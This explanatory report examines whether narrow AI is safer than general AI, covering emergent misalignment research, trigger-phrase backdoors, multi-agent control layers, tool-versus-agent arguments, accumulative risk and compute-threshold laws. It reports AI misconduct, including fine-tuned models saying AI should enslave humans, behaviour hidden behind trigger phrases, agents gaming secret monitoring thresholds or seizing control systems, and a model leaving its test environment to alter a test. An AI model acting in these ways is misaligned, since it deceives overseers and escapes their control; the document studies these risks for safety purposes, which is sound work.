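The paper "Emergent Misalignment" describes language models fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. The models were then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

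The training data was narrow, but the model remained general and its behaviour changed across many subjects. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model. It did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The second result means the flawed code alone can't be the cause. The model seems to have learned something from the assistant's apparent dishonesty.

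Researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation later that year in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally dubious characters in its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened this pattern. Weakening it artificially reduced the harmful answers, and so did further training on a few hundred good examples.

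*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead interprets the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The two accounts could both be true, since that training may normally suppress the dubious characters. On either account, the fine-tuning brought out behaviour the model had already learned from its broad training data.

A company that trains a model on accurate radiology reports has little reason to expect it to become hostile, because the models trained on secure code did not. However, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same kind of hostility in models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. A developer should therefore test a fine-tuned model on unrelated subjects as well as on scans.

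### Cutting a general model down to one skill

Developers could train a narrow model from scratch or extract the useful part of a general one, rather than hope that fine-tuning will remove unwanted abilities. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies both approaches.

To see when narrow training works, they used an artificial task in which some skills depend on others. The task was based on parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s in certain positions. Suppose a network has to find the parity of six positions. If it knows only five of the digits, it can do no better than guess, because the sixth can always reverse the answer, so it gets almost no reward for partial progress. But if it is also trained on the parity of the first three positions and of the last three, it can learn those easier skills and then combine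 them.

Michaud and colleagues found that networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of tasks to learn a narrow skill, because the easier tasks acted as a curriculum. Training only on the hard task could be far slower. If real skills have the same structure, some useful narrow products may have to start as broader models. CheXNet is a mild example, since it was trained on ordinary photographs before X-rays. It is unclear how many real tasks resemble parity, an unusual task in which a nearly complete answer earns no credit.

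Michaud and colleagues compared two methods of extracting one skill from a general model. Pruning removes parts of the network that the skill doesn't need. Distillation trains a smaller network to copy the large one's outputs on the chosen task. Pruning is difficult because skills are often spread across many parts of the network, and other skills use the same parts. Removing the parts used for unrelated skills might therefore damage the ability to read X-rays, while keeping every part that helps with X-rays might preserve some unrelated abilities.

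Pruning could still do better than distillation, especially with some further training to repair the damage. Michaud and colleagues also tried preparing the model before they cut it. They continued training it on the wanted task, but added a penalty:

total loss = error on the wanted task + λ × (combined size of the groups of weights)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a group of weights adds more to the penalty than it improves performance on the wanted task, training shrinks it towards zero, and the developer can then remove it. This tends to concentrate the wanted skill in the remaining weights, while the model loses abilities it is no longer trained on.

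These experiments show that developers can make a general model narrower, but they don't provide a guaranteed way to strip a large commercial model of every ability outside its intended task. Distillation has a safety advantage because the small network starts without the large one's abilities. It learns only from the outputs it is trained to copy, though a broad collection of outputs could give it many more abilities than the developer wants.

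### How to check what a product could do

A buyer or regulator would first need to know which model the product uses, what data it was trained on and what form its output takes. A model whose final layer produces 14 scores cannot write an essay, whatever the user asks. They could also disconnect the product from the internet. If it stops working, it may depend on a model running elsewhere, and the maker should explain which one.

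Testers would then need access to the model without the product's hidden instructions and filters. They could give it tasks in coding, chemistry, planning and other subjects, and see whether it did better than chance. The FDA's proposed tests, by contrast, examine the finished device.

A poor result might only mean that the model had stopped using an ability, so testers should also try to restore it. They could fine-tune the model on a few examples from another subject and do the same with an untrained network of the same design. Suppose the product's model reaches 80% on a coding test after 100 examples, while the untrained network needs 100,000. The product's model almost certainly knew a lot about coding already. Results for closely related tasks would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognises shapes in X-rays will also learn to recognise shapes in photographs more quickly.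 Another complication, found by Betley and colleagues, is that a model can learn to misbehave only when the question contains a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase would probably miss the misbehaviour.

If the model is general, its safety depends on the restrictions around it. Dreyer's slides *Narrow vs Generative AI*, which the FDA hosts but which are not FDA policy, propose four conditions for a low-risk generative product in medicine. The instructions to the model must be fixed, the user must be able to see the original scan, the user must be an expert in that kind of data, and someone must monitor how people use the product. A product that drafts reports for a radiologist to check against the X-ray could meet all four. Security specialists should also try to break the restrictions, and the maker should list every file, network and account that the model can reach.

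All these checks need repeating whenever the model changes, including when its owner updates it remotely. A rented chat model would fail on the first day if tested without its filters, so the company selling the product can honestly claim only that it is restricted, not that it is narrow.

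## Can many specialised systems add up to a general one?

A hospital could buy only products that really are narrow and then connect them. The argument that an X-ray classifier can't threaten the planet is about a single classifier, so it doesn't settle what a large collection of specialised systems could do.

Adding more specialised systems changes very little by itself. A computer with both CheXNet and Stockfish installed can read chest X-rays and play chess, but it can't do anything that neither program could do alone. New abilities appear only when one system's output becomes another's input, and then a person or a program has to decide which system runs next.

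### Superintelligence as a collection of services

The best-known account of such a collection is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler started from the way people make AI, through research and development, whereas earlier writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined a single machine that pursued its own goals and rewrote itself to become smarter. Research and development consists of tasks, such as choosing training data and testing the result, and AI can take over one task at a time. As it does, new systems arrive faster, including better systems for building AI. Each improvement helps produce the next, but the improvements are spread across many separate tools.

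Drexler called the end point Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, translates a document and stops, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal has no such stopping point.

No fixed list of services would cover every task, because people keep thinking of new ones. CAIS therefore includes a service that develops new services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, the slides for a talk in January 2019, Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of" the "G" in AGI. The services would have general ability only as a group, much as a city's residents can together perform surgery and repair trams even if no resident can do both. He also argued that a group of rational agents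 need not behave like a single agent with one goal.

He thought that single AGI agents offered "no compelling value", because customers want services and CAIS could provide them all. But he conceded that CAIS could help bad actors, produce addictive products, and make it easier for someone to build a dangerous AGI agent. That last risk is hard to remove, since a service that can develop almost any system can presumably develop an agent, and safety would then depend on people choosing not to ask for one.

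Some of Drexler's services also aren't narrow in the usual sense. He used translation as an example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe, and argued that it could draw on broad knowledge of the world while keeping to its task. A translator that knows that much may be able to do much besides translate, so it would be a broad system restricted to one task, like the X-ray product built on a rented chat model.

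### Finding the breadth in a worked example

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes four agents that produce a financial report together. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines everything into a summary. The paper assumes that none of the four could have produced the report alone.

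The group's breadth comes from Agent A. Suppose we replace only A with a fixed script that always runs B, C and D in that order and puts the results into a template. The group can report on thousands of companies, but because a programmer did all the planning in advance, it fails if someone asks for a school timetable or a company publishes its accounts in an unexpected format.

If Agent A is a general language model, it can break an unfamiliar request into steps, detect that a filing is missing and try something else. Most of the group's breadth then comes from that one model. It could still plan and write without the specialists, which would do nothing unless it gave them tasks.

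| How the group is coordinated | What the group can do | Main source of its breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | One kind of report | The programmer who chose the steps |
| General language model | Many tasks that the available services can support | The coordinating model |
| Script that can order new services | Any task for which it can get a working service built | The development service |
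| No coordinator; agents hire one another | Any task for which the agents can find suitable partners | Spread across the agents and the network |

With ten services, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to run four different ones in sequence. Nearly all of these are useless. A chess engine, for example, can't use a pneumonia score. Coordination matters so much because a person or another system has to find the useful sequences.

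Errors also accumulate over long sequences of steps. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a four-step job succeeds about 81% of the time and a 40-step job about 13%. A coordinator that recognised every failure and retried the step once would raise the 40-step figure to about 90%. But it would need some competence in translation, calculation and legal summary to recognise bad work in each.

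Specialised parts can add up to something general, but in every version that copes with unfamiliar tasks, the breadth comes from a general coordinator, a service that makes new services, or agents that are already fairly flexible. A set of classifiers connected by a fixed script has none of these.

### General ability from groups of agents

Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which would count as AGI alone. They call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". Similarly, a company can design and sell an aircraft that no employee could build alone.

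The main argument that specialised systems could add up to a general one is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This gives developers an incentive to make specialised agents and software that sends each job to the right one. Common standards make these agents easier to connect. The Model Context Protocol gives them a standard way to use tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets them communicate with one another. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to emerge.

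A network of specialised systems might become general without anyone noticing. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a network could become general gradually, as its members gained skills, or suddenly, when someone introduced a better coordinating program. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Some members could be human. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, the network would still count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

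The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment in which a network crosses the threshold. Its agents are mostly language models with tools, which are already general to some degree. The same was true of the agents that organised themselves to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. These cases suggest that moderately general systems can achieve more together, but they provide little evidence that narrow ones can.

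### Governing the network as well as its members

Testing each agent separately may miss dangers that arise when they interact. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking individual agents and assuring the safety of the whole system. For instance, a hospital might have one agent that is allowed to read patient records and another that is allowed to send email. Each could pass its own test, but together they could leak the records.

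Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, in the hope that a failure in one won't coincide with failures in the others:

- **Market design.** Agents trade inside a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner and may have to pay a deposit, which it forfeits if it causes harm. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop activity that escalates too quickly.
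- **Safety of each agent.** Before it joins, every agent must resist malicious instructions and stop on command. Stopping must extend to any work it has handed to other agents.
- **Monitoring.** Overseers look for sudden jumps in collective ability. They keep some warning thresholds secret, because agents that knew a limit might stay just below it.
- **Regulation.** The law assigns responsibility to a group of agents, as it does to a company, and insurers charge more for riskier ones.

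Under the market rules, a shared database could charge a high fee to an agent that fills it with text that is 95% redundant, because this makes searches slower and less accurate for every other agent. It would charge little to an agent that added new and verifiable information.

The paper describes several difficulties with these measures. A sealed environment is safest, but agents are useful only if they can affect the world outside it, and every connection is a possible way out. Human reviewers could face more requests than they can check. Safety tests cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. A powerful company, or the network itself, might also take over the central systems meant to control it. Many of the measures are not yet fully developed.

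They also depend on someone building the environment first. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that an agent economy could arise spontaneously, with no barrier between it and the human one. In practice, AI agents would just take part in the existing economy, which is what will happen by default.

### Do tools stay tools?

CAIS is reassuring only if developers keep making bounded services. People had been arguing about whether they would since 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a nonprofit concerned with AI risk for overlooking the difference between a tool and an agent.

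Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. A tool and an agent can both use the available data to calculate which action would do best on some measure. The tool then displays that action, while the agent carries it out. Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one, and nothing in that task calls for tricking a driver who prefers another. Karnofsky expected that even an AGI could work this way, because programmers could leave out the instruction to act. Some people might still build agents to gain power quickly, but he thought security was the way to stop them.

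Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued in his response, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, that displaying an answer is harder than it sounds. If a very advanced system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may have to trust the recommendation because they can't check it. Designers could require explanations that people understand, but a program that chooses explanations by their predicted effect on the user might learn to manipulate that user. He also denied that software naturally waits for approval, noting that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without it.

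These warnings apply to systems that plan across many fields and model their users. Google Maps does neither. It searches through roads, much as Stockfish searches through chess moves, so Karnofsky's example is better evidence about narrow tools than about the AGI he hoped to build.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, adds an economic argument. When one step in a process gets faster, the remaining steps increasingly determine the total time. If a person accounts for a share h of that time, and the software becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

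1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If a person takes up half the time in a trading system, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. A rival system without the person doesn't have this limit. People may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where human players work with engines, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

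Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their own data, computation and actions. For example, a program might have to find the dose, between 0 and 1, at which a chemical starts to harm cells. If it receives test results at random doses, it needs roughly a thousand of them to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it can choose each dose, it needs only ten tests, because it can test the midpoint of the remaining range and discard half each time. Similarly, a network can spend more computation on the difficult part of an image, and AlphaGo surpassed its human examples by playing against itself.

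But this argument uses "action" very broadly. An X-ray classifier that processes a cloudy patch twice is choosing its computation, but it can still only produce scores. AlphaZero chose the moves it learned from and remained a chess program. More freedom during training can make a system better at its task without giving it more tasks or access to the world.

Developments since then support Gwern's forecast for general AI. Chatbots that once only answered questions can now search the web, run code and work for hours. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are building agents because their users want them. It adds that training models to be more effective also tends to make them more driven, and cites an OpenAI model that left its test environment to repair a broken test. It is hard to identify Karnofsky's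 separate "execute" step in such a system, because the same model can describe a command or issue it, depending on which tools its operator has connected.

Single-purpose tools haven't disappeared, though. Drivers still use Google Maps for directions, and chess players use Stockfish to analyse their games. Most radiology products still leave the diagnosis to a doctor. Gwern anticipated some of this when he wrote that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents. Narrow tools also survive where the customer wants only an answer, or where a small program does the job more cheaply.

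Even in those fields, people can hand over decisions gradually. In the Swedish mammography trial, the software's score determined which scans got a second reader. This gave the software a decision that people had not previously left to a machine, without making it any more general.

### Many small harms

A collection of tools might also do damage without becoming a general agent. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes the decisive risk of a single, abrupt existential catastrophe from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

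To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 100, AI-related disruptions remove 5 points a year, and repairs restore 3. After 30 years, resilience has fallen to 40. A shock that removes 45 points, which the society could have survived at the start, would now make it collapse. If people respond to the damage by raising repairs to 5 points a year, the decline stops.

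Kasirzadeh's scenario combines several kinds of harm, which Jedlička (2026) summarises in *Why do we need social singularity*. Specialised systems could contribute to all of them, though the judgements below are rough.

| Part of the scenario | What specialised systems could contribute | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Recommending whatever keeps people watching | Persuasive conversation on any subject |
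| Insecurity | Designing biological material or finding certain software flaws | The planning and practical work of an attack |
| Surveillance and loss of trust | Recognising faces, voices and number plates | Very little, if a government supplies the cameras and the police |
| Economic disruption | Automated trading and the loss of particular jobs | The ability to replace people in nearly all jobs |
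| Rights infringement | Biased scores for medical care, loans or job applications | Very little, if institutions act on the scores |

Accumulative harm is therefore a more serious challenge to the claim that narrow AI is safe than the idea of an escaping classifier. No single system needs to be general, or even to malfunction. Grey and Segerie note that systemic risks can come from collective dynamics without any one AI behaving badly. Nobody has shown that such harms would add up to an irreversible collapse. Societies have absorbed many overlapping problems before, and the outcome depends heavily on how fast they repair the damage.

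Specialised systems are less likely to cause a decisive catastrophe on their own. Kasirzadeh notes that most writers attribute such events to AGI or superintelligence, although some include narrow systems with extreme abilities. Even the strongest candidates depend on other conditions, such as capable users for a biological design tool or missiles ready to launch when a warning system gives a false alarm.

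### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of control that could be permanent even without a collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI did the work, governments would have less reason to do so.

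In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, people would lose their influence as both customers and workers. In a milder version, they might stay prosperous through welfare payments or share ownership while AI systems made more and more of the important decisions. In the extreme version, they couldn't afford land, energy or food in an economy that no longer depended on them.

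Whether specialised systems could cause this depends on how many tasks they leave for people. Kulveit and colleagues observe that earlier machines automated particular jobs, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved into other roles. People still had to decide which sums to do on a calculator. The researchers think AI is different because it may compete with people in nearly every kind of mental work. In their simplified model of this transition, wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

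A large but incomplete set of narrow systems would resemble the earlier pattern. If companies automate 50 kinds of work a year and people find 50 new ones, human labour remains necessary indefinitely. But if a development service could automate each new kind of work within days, moving to another job would not protect workers. Drexler's collection could then make people economically unnecessary, even if every service was bounded and obedient. Systems like CheXNet are a long way from keeping up with every new kind of work because they need a new set of labelled examples for each job, while general models that need only an instruction are much closer.

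Culture may change with relatively little automation. Recommendation algorithms are specialised, yet people already adapt their videos and articles to suit them, so these narrow systems have some influence over what people make as well as what they see. But people are still the audience and most of the authors, so culture depends heavily on them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed and resisted, companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for governments to protect workers. Firms that kept people in charge might also lose to competitors that didn't.

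Jedlička finds this too mechanical. He argues that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows or reverses the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and change the rules, and different countries may take very different paths. In the resilience example, people would make more repairs as the damage became visible. Chin also sees much of the remedy in how societies introduce AI systems and whether people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs, rather than in the systems themselves.

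Resistance might not be peaceful. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very powerful AI could provoke major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives. If his objection is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but the transition could still be dangerous.

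## How do laws and proposals separate narrow systems from general ones?

Legislators who want to restrict the most powerful AI must also decide which systems to exempt. Few people think a chess app should need a government licence, but exempting every specialised system would exempt a program that designs nerve agents. Laws and proposals mostly rely on three tests: how many kinds of task a system can do, how much computation its developer used to train it, and whether it can do something especially dangerous.

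### What each test catches and misses

A breadth test easily separates a chatbot from Stockfish. It also fits the argument about loss of control, since permanently escaping human control would seem to require broad abilities. But it doesn't clearly classify borderline models such as AlphaFold 3, and it doesn't account for the field a narrow system works in.

A compute test counts FLOP, the arithmetic operations in training. Developers can estimate the total before they start. For a language model, the usual rule of thumb is:

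C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training computation, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of pieces of text the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its developer would know before training that it fell just under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

This test becomes less effective as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same level of ability, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years, and the limit would no longer cover it. The count also leaves out the computation a finished model uses when it works on a problem for hours.

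A capability test measures directly whether a model could cause harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It can catch a small specialised model that the other tests miss. However, testers can't examine a model until somebody has built it, and they may fail to bring out an ability it has. The same ability may also be useful in medicine, as it was in the drug-discovery program that proposed poisons.

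Which narrow systems a law covers depends on how it combines these tests. If a model must be both broad and large before the law applies, every narrow system is exempt, however dangerous. If being dangerous is enough, the law can cover narrow systems too, but developers of harmless ones may have to show that they are harmless.

### How far an X-ray classifier is from the limits

CheXNet is so far below any of the limits that a rough estimate is enough. A network of its design needs about 5.7 billion operations to process one image. In training, it must also work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many again, so the total is roughly 17 billion operations per image. The training set contained about 100,000 X-rays. If the network went through them ten times, which is an assumption, training took:

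17 billion × 100,000 × 10 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

A limit of 10²⁵ operations is about 600 million times higher. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second could finish the training in about three minutes, but would take more than 3,000 years to reach the limit. Reaching it with X-rays alone, again with ten passes, would take more than 7,000 X-rays of every person on Earth.

This estimate leaves out CheXNet's earlier training on ordinary photographs. Training on about 1.3 million photographs for 90 passes, typical figures for such a network, would add roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is over 100 times as much as the X-ray training, but the limit is still five million times the total.

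An X-ray product built on a broader model can come much closer to a compute threshold. Google made the smaller version of MedGemma from a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, which it had trained on about 4 trillion pieces of text. By the rule of thumb, training that Gemma model took about 10²³ FLOP, more than five million times as much as CheXNet's X-ray training.

Generating the practice games for AlphaZero's chess training took at most about 1.5 × 10²² operations, nearly a million times as many as CheXNet's X-ray training, for a system that can only play chess. That maximum assumes that all 5,000 chips generating the games ran at their top speed of 92 trillion simple operations per second for the full nine hours of training.

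### The European Union regulates models and uses separately

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose model by its breadth. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its maker sells it. A chat model therefore remains general-purpose even if customers see only a page for reading X-rays.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a rough numerical test. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines still exempt a model above that threshold if it does only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess.

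Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its maker must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The maker can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

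The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A specialised virus-design model therefore can't pose systemic risk under the Act, even if it could help cause a pandemic. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, which would cover many biological tools.

A separate set of duties depends on what a product is for. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. This category includes most diagnostic software. The maker has to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records and design the product so that people can oversee it. An X-ray classifier comes under these rules because its mistakes could hurt patients, not because it might threaten the planet.

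These duties have not started yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved the high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A single hospital product can come under both sets of rules. If a company builds an X-ray tool on a rented chat model, the model's maker has the general-purpose duties and the company has the high-risk ones. This division makes sense because the company knows how hospitals use its tool and the model's maker knows how it trained the model.

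### American state laws require both breadth and size

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models". These must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. They must also have been trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, a threshold ten times the EU's.

The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This threshold is far below a planetary catastrophe, but the law covers only harm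 from frontier models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). Amendments this year brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same subject.

Because these laws cover only models that are both broad and large, hospitals, game developers and nearly all university laboratories fall outside them. A company could also train an expert virology model of any size without coming under SB 53, as long as the model did nothing else. California's legislators evidently considered biological weapons, since their definition of catastrophic risk includes them, but they chose to regulate general assistants that might help someone make such a weapon and not specialised tools that might design one.

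### The lower limit for biological models

The United States briefly had a rule aimed at that gap. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about their training, security and safety test results for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order didn't ban any model, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

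The lower limit would have covered the largest version of Evo 2, one of the family of DNA models behind the AI-designed bacteriophages. Its developers trained that version, which has 40 billion weights, on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 22 times the biological limit. If the only limit had been a general one of 10²⁶ FLOP, nobody would have had to report the model.

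Evo 1, from the same family, would have fallen below the order's special limit. Training its 7 billion weights on about 300 billion DNA letters took only about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A lower limit would cover Evo 1, but it would also cover more models that are harmless. The special limit also wouldn't have applied to the program that proposed poisons, because that program worked with small molecules, not biological sequences.

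Still, the order was right to treat a specialised model in a dangerous field differently from one that plays chess. The type of training data is a crude way to identify such a field, but an official can check it without waiting to see what the finished model can do.

### A draft treaty that limits training

Some proposals go much further than reports and safety plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades.

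The coalition would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train a new model with as much compute as either. People could keep using existing AI that the coalition considered safe.

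Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable. Hostile governments could also check each other's use of computation, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which the coalition would locate and monitor.

Under the proposed agreement, the training limits depend on scale, not subject. A hospital could train another CheXNet without telling anyone. A developer repeating AlphaZero's chess training might need approval, since that training used close to 10²² operations. The largest Evo 2 model would exceed the prohibition threshold, even though it can't hold a conversation. A small program for designing poisons could fall far below the threshold for approval.

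The draft would also restrict research into algorithms that bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues describe these restrictions as narrowly targeted, but the boundary may be hard to draw because a better general method for training neural networks could help both an X-ray classifier and a chatbot.

They accept that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. Their main concern is a permanent loss of human control. They think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented disasters caused by tools, including the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. Given that priority, a limit that stops large general models but misses some small dangerous ones is reasonable, though it is a weaker choice for anyone equally worried about a pandemic that kills many millions of people.

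The Future of Life Institute's tiers are based on autonomy, generality and intelligence as well as computation. Proposals in national legislatures use simpler definitions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would define an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though the Secretary of Energy could change the definition with Congress's approval, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker of US legislation. A 2025 Senate bill on defence instead defines AGI by breadth. The bill tracker BillTrack50 summarises the definition as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, in contrast to narrow AI for specific domains. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted, but private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons'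 *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. They announced it on 3 September 2026 without releasing the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill they introduced on 23 September had a narrower definition than their first summary.

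Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

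The sponsors' press release of 23 September instead describes AI that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity (reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text in nearly the same way.

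The two definitions differ greatly in what they cover. Suppose a test covers 100 kinds of mental work, and a system equals people at 40 of them but is worse at the other 60. It could well be superintelligence under the earlier definition, which requires only that a system equal people across a broad range, as 40 arguably is. It would not qualify under the later one, because it would have to exceed people at most of the 100. A ban using the earlier definition would come closer to covering current general models.

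Neither definition describes an X-ray classifier or a chess engine. Stockfish exceeds every human in only one domain, not "most", and it can't plan anything beyond the board. Neither the early summary nor the press release mentions an exemption for specialised systems, but X-ray classifiers and chess engines wouldn't need one. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

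Two other parts of the bill don't depend on superintelligence. The first would pause development of "advanced" AI, which Stan reports means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. The second would then require companies to get a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the text defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions the ability to deceive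 people, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The ban could apply to a specialised system with the weapons trait, because one trait is enough. It might therefore cover a small model that gave real help with designing a pathogen, whereas SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk would not. Much would depend on how a regulator interpreted "uplift", because nearly any model that predicts toxicity could give a weapon designer a little help, as could a chemistry textbook.

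The trait about AI research might also cover some narrow systems. A specialised program that designed much faster AI chips could arguably "greatly accelerate" AI research without any of the broad abilities that people associate with superintelligence.

### Objections to the bill's definitions

Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026), an opinion article published the day after the announcement, argued that a ban on AI that equals or exceeds human abilities could in theory cover the software in basic computers and smartphones. The article left out that even the September summary required those abilities to span a broad range of domains or tasks. Without that condition, the definition would have a serious flaw, since a pocket calculator outperforms any person at arithmetic.

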